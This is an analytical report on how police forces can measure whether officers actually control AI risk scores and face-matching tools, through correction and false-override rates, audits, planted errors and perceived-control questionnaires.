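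According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the result. An officer who could not have known a score was wrong therefore does not deserve blame for approving it, even if she signed the form.

The four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out for effective oversight can help explain why oversight fails, but they do not measure how well it works. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is "sufficient", since this depends on the setting. Two officers could meet all four conditions and still differ greatly in how many errors they catch.

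### Better decisions and better outcomes

Sterz and colleagues use "meaningful" and "effective" oversight as synonyms, while the EDPS defines them separately. The EDPS calls oversight meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions and is more than a formality. It calls oversight effective if that involvement has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm or making decisions fairer.

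The definitions overlap, since better decisions usually lead to better outcomes, but a person's involvement can satisfy one without the other. Suppose the custody officer correctly lowers a score after an hour with the file, but the suspect has already spent the night in a cell because of the original score. Her involvement improved the assessment but came too late to prevent the harm, which a force would miss if it measured only the quality of final scores.

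Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, also judge oversight by its results, specifically how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The most demanding standard they describe is that the person and the software together do better than either would alone. To test this, a force would need to know how well its officers and the software each judge cases alone.

When the human contribution is in doubt and operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS also advises the organisation to presume that the decisions are automated and to provide effective oversight on that basis. The EDPS says that this practical advice is not an interpretation of the law.

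Suppose a police force finds that custody officers almost always adopt the risk score. Under the presumption, the force could not answer criticism by pointing out that an officer signs every decision. It would have to treat the software as the decision-maker and add effective checks. This puts the burden on the organisation that holds the records, which seems right because a suspect cannot prove that an officer failed to think.

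It is hard to decide what counts as heavy reliance. An external audit cited by the EDPS found that Spanish police followed VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. Such a figure is a good reason to investigate but is not conclusive, so a force should be able to rebut the presumption by showing that its officers catch errors.

### What an approve button can change

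How much a reviewer can do also depends on when the software involves them and what it does with their answer. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory of computation to describe the software as a program that pauses at certain points to consult an "oracle", an outside source of answers, here the human. The consultation is a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results. Stopping the program does not count as a result.

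This gives three main arrangements, which they illustrate with a route planner:

| Arrangement | Route planner | Custody risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring: no real queries | Offers one route, which the driver takes or ignores | Shows "high risk", which the officer approves or discards |
| Endpoint action: one real query, at the end | Offers several routes and the driver picks one | Shows a suggestion, and the officer enters low, medium or high |
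| Involved interaction: repeated real queries | Asks about the trip, calculates, asks again, and may suggest the train | Asks whether an arrest record is really the suspect's, recalculates, then asks about his current address |

A final approve button lets an officer stop an output from taking effect in one case, which may be all the control needed for a false face match. But the officer cannot use it to supply a better answer, correct the data or change the threshold, and rejecting one output does not change later ones. If the software scores everyone from one housing estate too high, the officer has to notice and reject each score separately, unless she can alert someone with the power to change the system.

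The value of rejecting an output also depends on what happens afterwards. If an officer discards a "low risk" rating for a domestic violence victim and nothing replaces it, the victim may be no safer. If the discarded score is passed to a colleague, the colleague may repeat the mistake.

The formal categories fit policing imperfectly. A program that stops has no output, but a police decision to do nothing is still an outcome for the person concerned. An officer who can only confirm or dismiss face matches would be a trivial monitor by the route planner's standard, yet she may prevent a wrongful arrest. "Trivial" describes only her influence on the calculation, since Chiodo and colleagues accept that stopping a process can be a crucial safety role.

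They prefer involved interaction because every question reveals something about how the software is reaching its result and gives the person another chance to correct it. But it also makes responsibility harder to assign, because many small human and machine choices contribute to the result. Their case is largely theoretical, and they warn that frequent interaction can hide superficial engagement. A designer could also build software that asks the officer ten questions and ignores the answers. An auditor can check for this by changing the answers and seeing whether the score changes.

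People may also use less control than the design gives them. Chiodo and colleagues class the banks' role in the SCHUFA case as a weak form of endpoint action that worked like trivial monitoring, because the banks relied so heavily on the credit score. The design sets only the upper limit on a reviewer's control, so measuring how much they actually use requires examining their decisions.

### Three rates

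Three figures describe what reviewers do with a system's outputs:

- The **agreement rate** is the share of all outputs that they leave unchanged.
- The **correction rate** is the share of wrong outputs that they put right.
- The **false override rate** is the share of correct outputs that they wrongly change.

False overrides, in which a person overrules a correct output, can be as serious as missed errors. In April 2025 two men brought guns into the Melbourne Cricket Ground although an AI scanner had correctly flagged them for further checks. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the staff who should have searched them never passed a metal detector over them.

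Suppose two teams of officers each review 10,000 risk assessments, which can only be "high" or "low". In each set, 800 are wrong. Each team overrides 500.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs put right | 150 | 450 |
| Correct outputs spoiled | 350 | 50 |
| Errors left after review | 1,000 | 400 |
| Agreement rate | 95% | 95% |
| Correction rate | 19% | 56% |
| False override rate | 3.8% | 0.5% |

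Both teams begin with 800 errors. Team A removes 150 and adds 350, which leaves 1,000, so the force would have done better to approve every automated assessment. Team B removes 450 and adds 50, which leaves 400, half the original number. The two teams have the same agreement rate, so they would look equally good to anyone who saw only that figure.

Team A's officers are still better than chance. If they had picked 500 outputs to override at random, they would have fixed about 40 errors and introduced about 460, leaving 1,220. They override wrong outputs at about five times the rate of correct ones, but correct outputs are so much more common that the officers still introduce more errors than they fix. With these numbers, a team that catches 19% of errors has to keep its false override rate below about 1.6% to improve on the software.

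The totals can also hide which errors a team catches. Suppose 500 of the 800 wrong scores are too high and 300 are too low. Team B could reach its 56% by correcting 450 of the high ones and none of the low ones. Its officers would protect suspects from unjustified detention but miss every dangerous person the software underrated. Forces should therefore calculate the rates separately for each kind of error. Where there are enough cases, they should also calculate them for each officer, because one very careful reviewer can give a team a respectable average even if several others approve everything.

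### Separating skill from willingness to intervene

An officer can raise her correction rate by overriding more often. If she rejected every score, she would correct all the errors but also override every correct score. A high correction rate is therefore evidence of skill only if the false override rate is low.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on uncertain evidence, combines the two rates. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using it to study oversight. Each output makes the officer suspicious to some degree, and she overrides it when her suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong outputs tend to cause more suspicion than correct ones, but some correct outputs cause more suspicion than some wrong ones.

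Her skill, or sensitivity, is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong outputs and for correct ones. Her criterion is the amount of suspicion she needs before she intervenes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formulas for people who check AI-assisted work. With *H* for the correction rate and *F* for the false override rate, they are:

sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

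criterion *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 2.5% becomes about −1.96. A sensitivity of 0 means the officer cannot tell wrong outputs from correct ones. A higher criterion means she is more reluctant to intervene.

| | *z*(*H*) | *z*(*F*) | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | −0.89 | −1.77 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
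| Team B | 0.16 | −2.55 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

The teams are almost equally reluctant to intervene, but Team B is much better at recognising errors. Team A would do worse if it intervened more often, and little better if it intervened less. If both kinds of error are equally bad, officers with Team A's skill would, at their best threshold, fix about eight wrong scores and spoil about six correct ones out of 10,000. They need better information or training, or a different task. Team B is slightly too cautious, and could reduce its errors from 400 to about 370 by intervening more often.

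The best threshold changes if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Suppose leaving a wrong score in place does 10 units of harm and spoiling a correct one does 1. Approving everything would then cause 8,000 units of harm. Team A's 650 missed errors and 350 spoiled scores would cause 6,850, so its reviews would be worthwhile after all. A force therefore has to decide how bad each mistake is before it can judge whether its officers intervene too often.

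The theory also explains why frequent agreement can be sensible. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that the best reviewer sets a lower threshold of evidence for treating something as a threat when the system has raised an alert. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) finds that leaning towards acceptance improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can make them worse when the person is more accurate. A good reviewer will therefore agree with accurate software more often than if she had not seen its output.

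Two ways of presenting the same software can lead to equally accurate decisions even if people require more evidence with one than with the other, so measuring accuracy does not solve the problem of the agreement rate. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that studies miss this difference when they report only accuracy and agreement. In policing, one screen might lead officers to detain more harmless people and another to release more dangerous ones, with the same total number of errors.

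The calculation assumes, among other simplifications, that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for wrong and correct outputs. A force that doubts these assumptions can still report the correction and false override rates, which do not depend on the theory.

### Why agencies rarely know these rates

Any force that logs the software's output and the officer's final decision can calculate its agreement rate. The other two rates also require knowing which outputs were wrong.

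The police can often find out whether an identity match was correct. A name check or fingerprints may show within minutes that they have stopped the wrong person. But if an officer dismisses an alert and the person walks away, nobody may ever learn whether the alert was right.

Predictions are harder to check because the police act on them, which changes the outcome. Suppose software rates 100 domestic violence victims as being at high risk, and 40 of them would be attacked again without help. The police protect all 100 and prevent half of the attacks. The records then show 20 attacks, so the software appears to have been wrong about 80 victims instead of 60. If an officer approved the rating of a victim whom the police saved from an attack, the officer would appear to have missed an error. Detention has an even stronger effect, since a person in custody has little opportunity to commit a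 predicted burglary.

Police attention can also make scores look more accurate than they are. If officers watch people with high scores more closely, they will discover more of those people's offences, while offences by people with low scores may go unnoticed. The resulting records would make correct overrides look like mistakes.

Even complete records could not show that a single probability was wrong. If a tool gives someone a 30% chance of reoffending, he will probably not reoffend, but the score could still be right if he does. A force can check whether about 30% of people with that score reoffend, but this tests the software, not an officer's decision in one case. To judge that decision, the force needs another standard, such as whether the score used the correct records or what a panel of experienced officers would have concluded from the full file.

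Langer, Baum and Schlicker apply signal detection to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, but point out that somebody must first decide what counts as unfair. Some definitions of fairness conflict, so a reviewer could have a high correction rate under one definition and a low rate under another.

Agencies also rarely record the officer's own judgement before she sees the software's output. If the software's rating is "high" and she enters "high", she may have reached the same view herself or copied it. Suppose she would have disagreed with 1,500 of the 10,000 scores on her own but overrides only 500. She has then accepted 1,000 scores she would otherwise have disagreed with. This is good if the software was right in most of those cases and bad if she was, but an ordinary log does not show that the software changed her decisions.

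The EDPS suggests that operators could record their own decision before seeing the software's output when the task is not urgent. This would show how often the software changes their minds, but not whether the operator or the software was right, so errors would still need a separate check.

### Planted errors, timing and second opinions

Planted errors avoid the problem of unknown outcomes because the tester knows the right answer. Airport security already uses Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable times and immediately shows operators whether they found or missed one. A police force could similarly mix known false matches into a queue of facial recognition alerts, along with known true matches to measure how often reviewers wrongly reject a correct match.

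Planting errors is the most direct way to measure the correction rate, but the results apply only to the kinds of error planted. Testers can easily find a lookalike, but creating a realistic case file with one subtle mistake takes a lot of work. Officers who recognise the tests may also be more careful with them than with real cases. The force must withdraw every planted output before anyone acts on it.

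Small tests give imprecise estimates of how well an individual officer detects errors. If an officer catches 11 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 74%. If she catches 110 of 200, the range narrows to about 48% to 62%. A perfect result on a small test also makes her estimated sensitivity infinite, so *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* uses a standard adjustment that adds half a case to the number caught and one to the total. Five out of five then becomes 5.5 out of six, or about 92%.

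**Review time** is easy to record, but it can only show that control was missing, because a long review is not necessarily a careful one. Time limits are most useful for checking whether the employer gives officers enough time. If reading a typical file takes six minutes and the rota allows two, no officer can do the job properly.

In a blind second review, another officer assesses the same case without knowing the first officer's decision. The EDPS notes that this encourages independent judgement. To measure control, the force should also hide the software's output from the second officer, since otherwise both officers may follow it. Disagreements then show which cases deserve a closer look. Agreement is weaker evidence because both officers may make the same mistake.

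**Audits of agreements** look for errors among the outputs that officers left unchanged. Auditing only the overrides would not reveal these missed errors, though supervisors may prefer it because overrides are fewer and often come with a written reason. Sterz and colleagues warn that having to file a report can discourage officers from overriding at all, and auditing only the overrides would add to this pressure.

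Auditors can estimate the correction rate without checking every case by auditing both agreements and overrides. Suppose they draw 400 of Team A's 9,500 agreements at random and find that 27 were wrong. This suggests about 640 missed errors across all the agreements. They also find that 30% of the team's 500 overrides were right, which makes 150 corrections. The estimated correction rate is therefore 150 out of 790 errors, or 19%. Allowing for chance in the sample of agreements, the rate probably lies between about 14% and 25%, which is precise enough to tell Team A from Team B.

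This works only if the auditors can recognise a wrong output. They can do so fairly reliably for mistaken identities and faulty records, but for predictions they have to rely on their own judgement of the file. They should make that judgement before they see the software's score, because auditors are subject to automation bias too.

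## What is perceived control, and how is it measured?

Asking reviewers whether they feel in control takes much less time and skilled staff than planting errors and auditing files. The most established way to measure this feeling comes from the theory of planned behaviour, which psychologists developed to explain why people do or don't act as they intend. The theory includes a definition of perceived control, a method for scoring it, and the conditions under which a person's belief about their control can stand in for their actual control.

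### From a belief to an action

The social psychologist Icek Ajzen, in *Theory of planned behavior* (1991), treats the intention to do something as the central factor in whether a person does it. Three things shape that intention:

- **Attitude** is how good or bad the person thinks it would be to do it.
- **Subjective norm** is whether they think the people who matter to them would approve.
- **Perceived behavioural control** is how easy or difficult they think it would be.

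Suppose a custody officer is considering lowering a suspect's reoffending score from high to medium. She thinks the change would prevent an unjustified night in a cell, expects her sergeant to approve, and believes she has the time and authority to make it. She will probably intend to lower the score. Whether she does also depends on her actual control, because the software may require an inspector's password to lower a rating.

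Ajzen has revised the role of perceived control in his theory more than once. In the original version from the 1980s, feeling able to do something affected whether favourable attitudes became intentions and whether intentions became actions, but it did not by itself make people want to do it. The 1991 version made perceived control a direct cause of both intention and action, and later versions returned to the original idea.

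The original idea of perceived control fits reviewers better. An officer who knows she can overrule any score has no reason to do so unless she thinks the score is wrong. If she reports complete control and never overrules a score, she may simply agree with the software.

Hagger, Cheung and colleagues (2022), including Ajzen, tested the idea in *Perceived Behavioral Control Moderating Effects in the Theory of Planned Behavior*, using 39 sets of health data with 13,121 participants. Intentions predicted behaviour better when people felt more in control, but perceived control did not change how strongly attitudes or social pressure predicted intentions. The results varied widely between studies for reasons the team could not identify. All the data came from two of the researchers' own laboratories and concerned behaviour such as exercise and drinking, so they offer only indirect support for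 applying the theory to a police officer using a risk score.

### "I can do it" and "it is up to me"

Perceived control has two parts. Self-efficacy, or capacity, is the belief that you can do something. Controllability, or autonomy, is the belief that doing it is up to you. Ajzen's *Constructing a Theory of Planned Behavior Questionnaire* gives a model question for each, written for patients who have just had surgery. The patients rate how much they agree that they can exercise three times a week ("I am confident that I can exercise") and that whether they exercise is their decision ("up to me").

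An experienced officer may be sure she can recognise a bad score but need an inspector's permission to change it, while a recruit may be free to change any score but not know what it means. If a force averaged each person's answers to the two questions, both averages could fall in the middle of the scale, even though the officer needs more authority and the recruit needs training.

Researchers disagree about whether the two parts should count as separate causes of intention. In 2001 the psychologists Christopher Armitage and Mark Conner proposed separating them. Ajzen replied in 2002 that they are better understood as components of one overall sense of control.

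Hyland, Boduszek and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating the Latent Structure of the Theory of Planned Behavior*, compared the two versions using questionnaires from 259 Irish police officers. The study concerned counselling, not software. The officers read about someone who had witnessed a severe road accident six weeks earlier and had become too anxious to leave the house. They imagined themselves in that person's position and answered questions about seeing a psychologist within the next week. Three questions measured self-efficacy and three measured external control, which the researchers define as the belief that the necessary resources are available.

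Separating the two parts made the model fit the answers slightly better, raising its score from 0.86 to 0.89 on a standard index where 1 is a perfect fit. Hyland and colleagues call this a good fit, but both scores fall below the 0.90 they cite as adequate. Self-efficacy was by far the strongest predictor of the intention to see a psychologist, and external control had no detectable effect once the model included the other predictors.

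The model explained 92.6% of the variation in intentions, a remarkably high share. *Intentions to participate in counselling among front-line, at-risk Irish government employees*, which appears to analyse the same 259 people with different methods, explained 49.9% with a single control factor and another 8.9% with two. Part of the difference is probably because the first model corrects for measurement error and includes age and length of service. The questions on self-efficacy and intention were also very similar. One asked whether officers would have the ability to take part in counselling within the next week, and another how likely they were to intend to.

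External control may still matter to police officers who review software, because a supervisor or a force policy can stop an officer from changing a score, whereas seeing a psychologist is largely a private choice. The study's three questions on external control were also only loosely related to one another, which makes any effect harder to detect. Almost 80% of the officers in the study had served for two years or less, and it did not check whether any of them later sought counselling.

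The officers handed in their anonymous questionnaires in sealed envelopes to a superior. This method would be a bigger problem in a study of overrides, because some officers might hesitate to report that they ignore software their superiors have told them to use.

### Scoring two officers with the same software

Perceived control depends on what people expect to help or hinder them. Ajzen expresses this as a sum:

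*PBC* ∝ Σ *cᵢpᵢ*

*PBC* is perceived behavioural control. For each factor *i*, *c* is how strongly the person believes the factor will be present, and *p* is the factor's power to make the action easier or harder. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the total is useful only for comparing people or situations.

Suppose two custody officers use the same software under the same written rules and differ only in whether they expect a supervisor to question them after an override. Belief strength runs from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely), and power runs from −3 (makes overruling much harder) to +3 (makes it much easier).

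| What the officer expects | Power | Strength for A | Product for A | Strength for B | Product for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To have the full case file | +3 | 6 | +18 | 6 | +18 |
| To be short of time | −2 | 5 | −10 | 5 | −10 |
| To face questions after an override | −2 | 1 | −2 | 6 | −12 |
| Total | | | **+6** | | **−4** |

Officer B feels less able to overrule the software, although the software, the rules and her training have not changed. Zero has no special meaning on this scale, so her negative total does not mean that she has less than no control.

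Officer B's force could try to change either number in the last row. It could question officers less often after overrides, which would lower the strength of her belief, or it could make the questions less daunting. Suppose Officer C expects questions as much as B does, but her supervisor is fair and she doesn't mind explaining herself. The power of that factor is then 0 instead of −2, and her total is +8, which is higher than A's.

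Because the two ratings are multiplied, this ranking depends on where each scale puts its zero, and that choice is arbitrary. A researcher could just as reasonably score belief strength from −3 to +3, by subtracting 4 from each answer. A's total would then be +10, B's 0 and C's +4. C scores higher than A on perceived control with the first scale but lower with the second, although neither person's answers have changed.

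In *The Theory of Planned Behavior*, Ajzen acknowledges that formulas of this kind have been "only partly successful" and suggests rescaling the answers. The formula is therefore more useful for finding out why officers feel unable to overrule a system than for ranking them by how much control they feel. Researchers can measure officers' overall sense of control by asking them directly.

### When a feeling can stand in for the real thing

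Perceived control can substitute for actual control only to the extent that the perception is accurate, a condition Ajzen makes explicit in the theory. Hagger and colleagues explain that most studies still make this substitution because the factors behind actual control are hard to measure, and that doing so assumes people judge their own control reasonably well.

A questionnaire can establish only how much control reviewers believe they have. A police force that wants to know whether its reviewers are really in control cannot assume that this belief is accurate.

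The assumption is also more reliable for exercise than for reviewing scores. Someone who wrongly thinks she can go running three times a week will probably find out within two weeks, but a custody officer who approves a wrong score may never hear about it, so she can keep overestimating her ability for years. Ajzen warned in 1991 that perceived control may be unrealistic when people know little about the behaviour, when requirements or resources have changed, or when the situation includes something new. A police force that introduces unfamiliar software and updates it every few months could easily meet all three conditions.

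Perceived and actual control can combine in four ways:

| | High actual control | Low actual control |
|---|---|---|
| **High perceived control** | An officer rejects nearly all the false face matches that testers plant, and knows her results | A custody officer is sure he would notice a bad score, but his screen leaves out the arrest records behind it |
| **Low perceived control** | An analyst reliably spots wrong birth dates in passenger matches, but mistakenly thinks only her supervisor may discard a match | An airport officer sees a red light with no explanation, has to hold the passenger, and knows he cannot judge whether the system is right |

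If 80 out of 100 reviewers say they feel in control, all 80 could be like the officer who catches planted matches, or all 80 like the custody officer with the incomplete screen, because both officers would give the same answer.

The custody officer's case is the most dangerous because neither he nor his managers have any reason to look for a problem. The airport officer may at least complain that he cannot see why the light is red. The analyst's problem is probably the easiest to solve, since she only needs to be told the rule.

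Until somebody does, her mistaken belief will keep her from discarding the false matches she notices, so passengers will face the same delays as if she had not noticed them. Feeling powerless can therefore make a reviewer less effective. Confidence does not make the custody officer more effective, however, because the missing records still won't appear on his screen.

### Control over which action?

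The question "Do you feel in control of the system?" is too vague to be much use. An officer might say yes because she knows how to log in, because she can dismiss an alert, or because she thinks she would notice a mistake.

Ajzen advises researchers to define a behaviour by its target, action, context and time before they write any questions. For a custody officer, the behaviour could be replacing (action) the software's reoffending score (target) when the case file contradicts it (context) in the next three months (time).

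Most research that applies the theory to technology looks at a different action, using the technology at all. Newcastle University's review of the theory describes an influential version that Shirley Taylor and Peter Todd tested in a 1995 study of 786 students and a university computing centre. This version divides control into confidence in one's own ability to use the technology, resources such as time and money, and compatibility with existing equipment. A later study in the review asked drivers whether they intended to operate automated cars, and the theory explained more than 60% of the variation in their answers.

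These questions can help a manager learn whether staff will adopt a new tool, but the manager will learn very little from them about whether staff can overrule it. Suppose approving a score takes one click, while changing it requires a written explanation and a supervisor's signature. An officer could truthfully give the highest rating for control over using the software and the lowest for control over rejecting its output. Managers who make the tool easier to use by speeding up approvals may raise the first rating without affecting the second.

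Questions about overruling must treat noticing a wrong score and changing it as separate abilities. Ajzen's concept covers control over performing an action, not over its outcome, so an officer may believe she can enter a lower rating without expecting the suspect to be released.

The following questions were written to illustrate how a researcher could ask about overruling and are not a tested questionnaire. Officers would answer each on a scale from 1 to 7, thinking of their custody work over the next three months.

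1. **Capacity to notice:** "If a score counts an arrest that belongs to someone else, I am confident that I will notice before I sign."
2. **Capacity to act:** "When the case file contradicts the score, I am confident that I can enter a different one."
3. **Autonomy:** "When the case file contradicts the score, it is up to me whether I enter a different one."
4. **Control belief:** "If I enter a lower score than the software's, a supervisor will question me."

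The fourth question measures only how strongly respondents believe something, so it needs a follow-up question about how much harder it would be to enter a lower score because of the questioning.

The first question is the most useful for checking whether officers' feelings of control are accurate, especially when it asks for a number, as in "How many out of ten scores with this mistake would you notice?" If officers answer eight on average but catch only four out of ten planted mistakes, they overestimate how often they catch that kind of error by 40 percentage points. A rating of 6 out of 7 can't be compared directly with the share of mistakes they catch.

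Before settling on the questions, researchers should ask a small group of officers to list anything that would make overruling the software easier or harder. Ajzen recommends this kind of pilot study because people may have concerns the researcher has not thought of. Officers might mention a slow computer or an inspector who once reprimanded a colleague for an override. The pilot can also reveal questions that nearly everyone answers with a 6 or 7. Hagger and colleagues note that this clustering on one side of a scale makes it harder to detect how perceived control interacts with other variables.

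Researchers who study exercise often have to ask participants months later what they did. A police force can log every override instead, so it could compare officers' answers with their later decisions, as long as this didn't expose individuals to their supervisors.

### Agency, trust and confidence

Perceived control is easy to confuse with several other feelings, including what psychologists call the sense of agency, the feeling of causing an action and its effects. Perceived control concerns what a person believes she could do, whereas the sense of agency concerns what she feels she is doing or has done. For example, an officer who approves a high-risk score knowing she could have changed it has high perceived control. But if the screen had already filled in the rating and the reasons, she may hardly feel that the decision was her own.

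She may also trust the software. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reviews research that treats trust in automation as an attitude that determines how much people rely on the automation. Trust and perceived control can both be high, as when an officer feels free to reject any score but sees no need to. They can also both be low, as when an officer thinks the software is useless but still has to follow it.

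Researchers measure trust with questionnaires, from behaviour, or from physical signs such as how well the skin conducts electricity, which tends to fall as trust rises. Li and colleagues list how often people agree with the system as one behavioural measure. This measure can mislead in policing, because officers may agree with a system they distrust if they fear the consequences of overruling it. A researcher who recorded only their agreement would mistake a lack of perceived control for trust.

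Confidence is the belief that a particular judgement is correct. The officer at the end of her shift may doubt that the suspect is high risk but approve the score anyway. Another may be certain that the score is wrong but think he has no power to change it. If a survey's only question is "How confident are you when you use the system?", the answers could reflect any of these feelings.

### Expecting to answer for a decision

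Felt accountability is a person's sense that they will have to answer for a decision. It can differ from their legal position. An officer may worry about an investigation that the law makes very unlikely, or approve scores casually without realising that a court could question her about them. Overman and Schillemans (2022), in *Toward a Public Administration Theory of Felt Accountability*, argue that formal accountability can work properly only if people believe that someone will hold them to account.

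Schillemans, Overman and Fawcett (2021), in *Understanding felt accountability*, give a more detailed definition for the heads of public agencies. An agency head feels accountable if she expects to have to explain important decisions to a parent department, considers that department legitimate, and believes it has the expertise to judge those decisions. The study drew on survey answers from 498 agency heads in seven countries.

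Under this definition, the same expectation can affect two police officers differently. Both may expect questions after overriding the software. An officer who thinks her supervisor understands the software may prepare a careful explanation, while one who thinks her supervisor doesn't understand it may conclude that no explanation would help. In Ajzen's formula, they would assign different power to the same factor.

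Overman, Neo and Hall (2026) found in *The Emotional Backlash of Public Accountability* that legal accountability can trigger anxiety and distress in police officers. The emotional response depended on whether officers saw the process as relevant to police work, expected and fair, and on how much power they felt they had over the situation.

Feeling more accountable can therefore mean perceiving less control. Officer B feels less able to overrule the software because she expects to answer for overruling it. If her supervisors never question her about the scores she approves, approving is also safer for her, whether or not the score is right. Asking only "Do you feel accountable for your decisions?" would not reveal this difference, so researchers should ask about approvals and overrides separately.

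### A test with a terrorism suspect

*AI-assisted risk assessment in investigative contexts* (Akue, 2026) describes the plan for a 2026 experiment at Brunel University of London to test whether an AI risk score changes how responsible security professionals feel for a decision. The experiment is for a master's dissertation, and the plan is on the website of the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales.

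Participants read about a possible terrorist over three screens, because real analysts rarely receive all their information at once. The case describes the person's online searches, finances, associates, travel and purchases. Each is potentially suspicious but has a plausible innocent explanation, and none is conclusive. A control group decides without any AI. Four other groups also see a simulated risk score, the model's accuracy as a percentage, and a suggested action. Afterwards, participants briefly explain their reasoning. The survey takes about ten minutes.

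Akue sought at least 120 valid responses, or about 24 in each of the five groups, from people who work or have worked in law enforcement or intelligence. With groups this size, a comparison between two of them has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists consider large. Combining the four AI groups into two groups of 48 would lower that threshold to about 0.6. The experiment could easily miss a moderate effect, so a finding of "no significant difference" would not show that AI leaves people's sense of responsibility unchanged.

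The dissertation was due in September 2026, but no results appear to have been published by early December.

Akue writes that the difference between legal and felt accountability "has never been measured empirically before". This is doubtful as a general claim. *A validated measurement for felt relational accountability in the public sector* (Overman, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2021) had already provided a questionnaire for felt accountability, and the survey of agency heads appeared in the same year. It is more plausible that nobody had tested how an AI risk score affects felt responsibility among counter-terrorism professionals, but even that is hard to establish without a thorough search of research on the military, medicine and other fields.

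The plan also states that the EU's AI Act makes the human operator fully legally accountable, but the Act's oversight duties fall on providers and deployers. An analyst who felt less responsible after seeing a score could therefore be right about her position under the Act.

An online survey is better suited to studying felt responsibility than felt accountability. Participants can report whether a decision feels like their own, but they know that no supervisor or court will ask them to defend it. Akue also made the case ambiguous on purpose, so the imaginary suspect has no true risk level. This is a good way to test whether a score sways people when the evidence is inconclusive. But without a true risk level, the software's output cannot be wrong, so the experiment cannot show whether the participants who feel most responsible are also the best at correcting it.

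## How much control do officers think they have, and what does the public expect?

No published survey appears to have asked police officers how able or free they feel to overrule an AI system. Researchers have asked officers whether they want AI, understand it, trust it or would use it. The answers give a fair idea of how much control officers would like, but not of how much they think they have when an AI system gives them a score. Researchers have asked the public more directly about human control, though mostly about who should decide and rarely about what that person must be able to do.

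### What investigators want to check

For *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement*, Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 criminal investigators from three teams in a British law enforcement agency. The agency was planning software to help investigators work through large amounts of potentially distressing material. The researchers asked first about existing practice and then about what the new system should do. They were not allowed to record the interviews, so they worked from notes, which yielded 827 separate requirements.

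One investigator wanted a person to look at the incoming data before the software runs, because some of it depends on context that AI might miss. Another wanted regular updates to the categories the software can predict and wider agreement about what those categories should be.

Several wanted a person to assess the results afterwards, and one could not imagine passing an output on without being certain of it. They asked for a short report explaining each output, and one suggested a confidence score. One also wanted to be able to decide manually, whatever the software predicted. Two were happy to spend time giving feedback or explaining their corrections to help the tool improve. Suggestions for how often to check the whole system ranged from once a month to once a year.

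These requests cover much of what Sterz and colleagues think an overseer needs, especially knowledge of the case and the power to change the result. However, the investigators also hoped the software would reduce their manual work and their exposure to disturbing material. If they have to check every output against the original material, they still have to look at it. The prototype may add to this work because it uses several models for each category to avoid missing a crime. If a flag from any one model is enough, the prototype will miss less but produce more false alarms, which one investigator already complained about in an existing tool.

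The investigators thought full automation unlikely because crime, social norms and government guidance keep changing, and because some judgements depend on human intuition. These changes mean that somebody has to keep the system up to date, but a specialist could do that every month without anyone reviewing individual outputs. The need for intuition is a better argument for individual review, although the investigators' view partly reflects the tools they knew. One had never seen an automated tool as effective as manual interpretation, and might think differently after using a better one.

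Nine public safety professionals expressed similar wishes in *Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals* (2026), which tested AI summaries of video from ground robots. Seven liked the summaries, and five stressed that such tools must stay within workflows users control. One explained, "AI can't testify in court; we still have to make the final call." That is a good reason to give a person the decision, but it does not mean the person could notice if the summary had left out an important minute of video.

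Both studies describe the control people want from new tools, but neither measured how much control people had, or thought they had, over a system they used every day.

### Being willing to use the software

Questions about using AI are much more common. Sha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Current Status and Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Application in Police Law Enforcement*, surveyed 180 officers in one Chinese city and interviewed 20 of them. They report that more than 60% of police did not know enough about AI. One officer had spent a long time learning a platform, only for a new one to replace it, and now had to ask younger colleagues for help every day. Another missed a training course because his station was short of staff.

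These officers described a lack of control over using the software. That probably also makes it harder for them to overrule the software, since someone who struggles to run a search may not know what a normal result looks like. But an older officer who needs help with the screen might still recognise an implausible result that a younger colleague would accept.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 200 officers in another city and received 191 valid responses. Each officer read about a program called "Smart Brain 800". In one version, it looked up information about a vehicle, which the researchers considered an objective task. In the other, it helped trace a hit-and-run vehicle, which takes more personal judgement. Some officers learned little more than the program's name, others also learned how it reached its results, and a third group received a further explanation of its computing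 abilities.

The officers then rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood this use of AI, how accurate they thought it was, how well it would do the task, and how willing they would be to use it. They trusted it more and were more willing to use it for looking up vehicles. The type of task mattered less when they knew more about how the program worked.

Sha and colleagues conclude that trust explains why the task affected willingness. The experiment does not establish this, because officers reported their trust and willingness at the same time, and either could have influenced the other. The published figures also call for caution, because one table gives a correlation of 0.83 between transparency and willingness but wrongly leaves it unmarked as statistically significant. With 191 people, a correlation that large would be significant.

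None of the questions covered what officers would do if the program identified the wrong car. An officer might be very willing to use the program because he expects he can ignore its mistakes, or because he expects never to have to question it.

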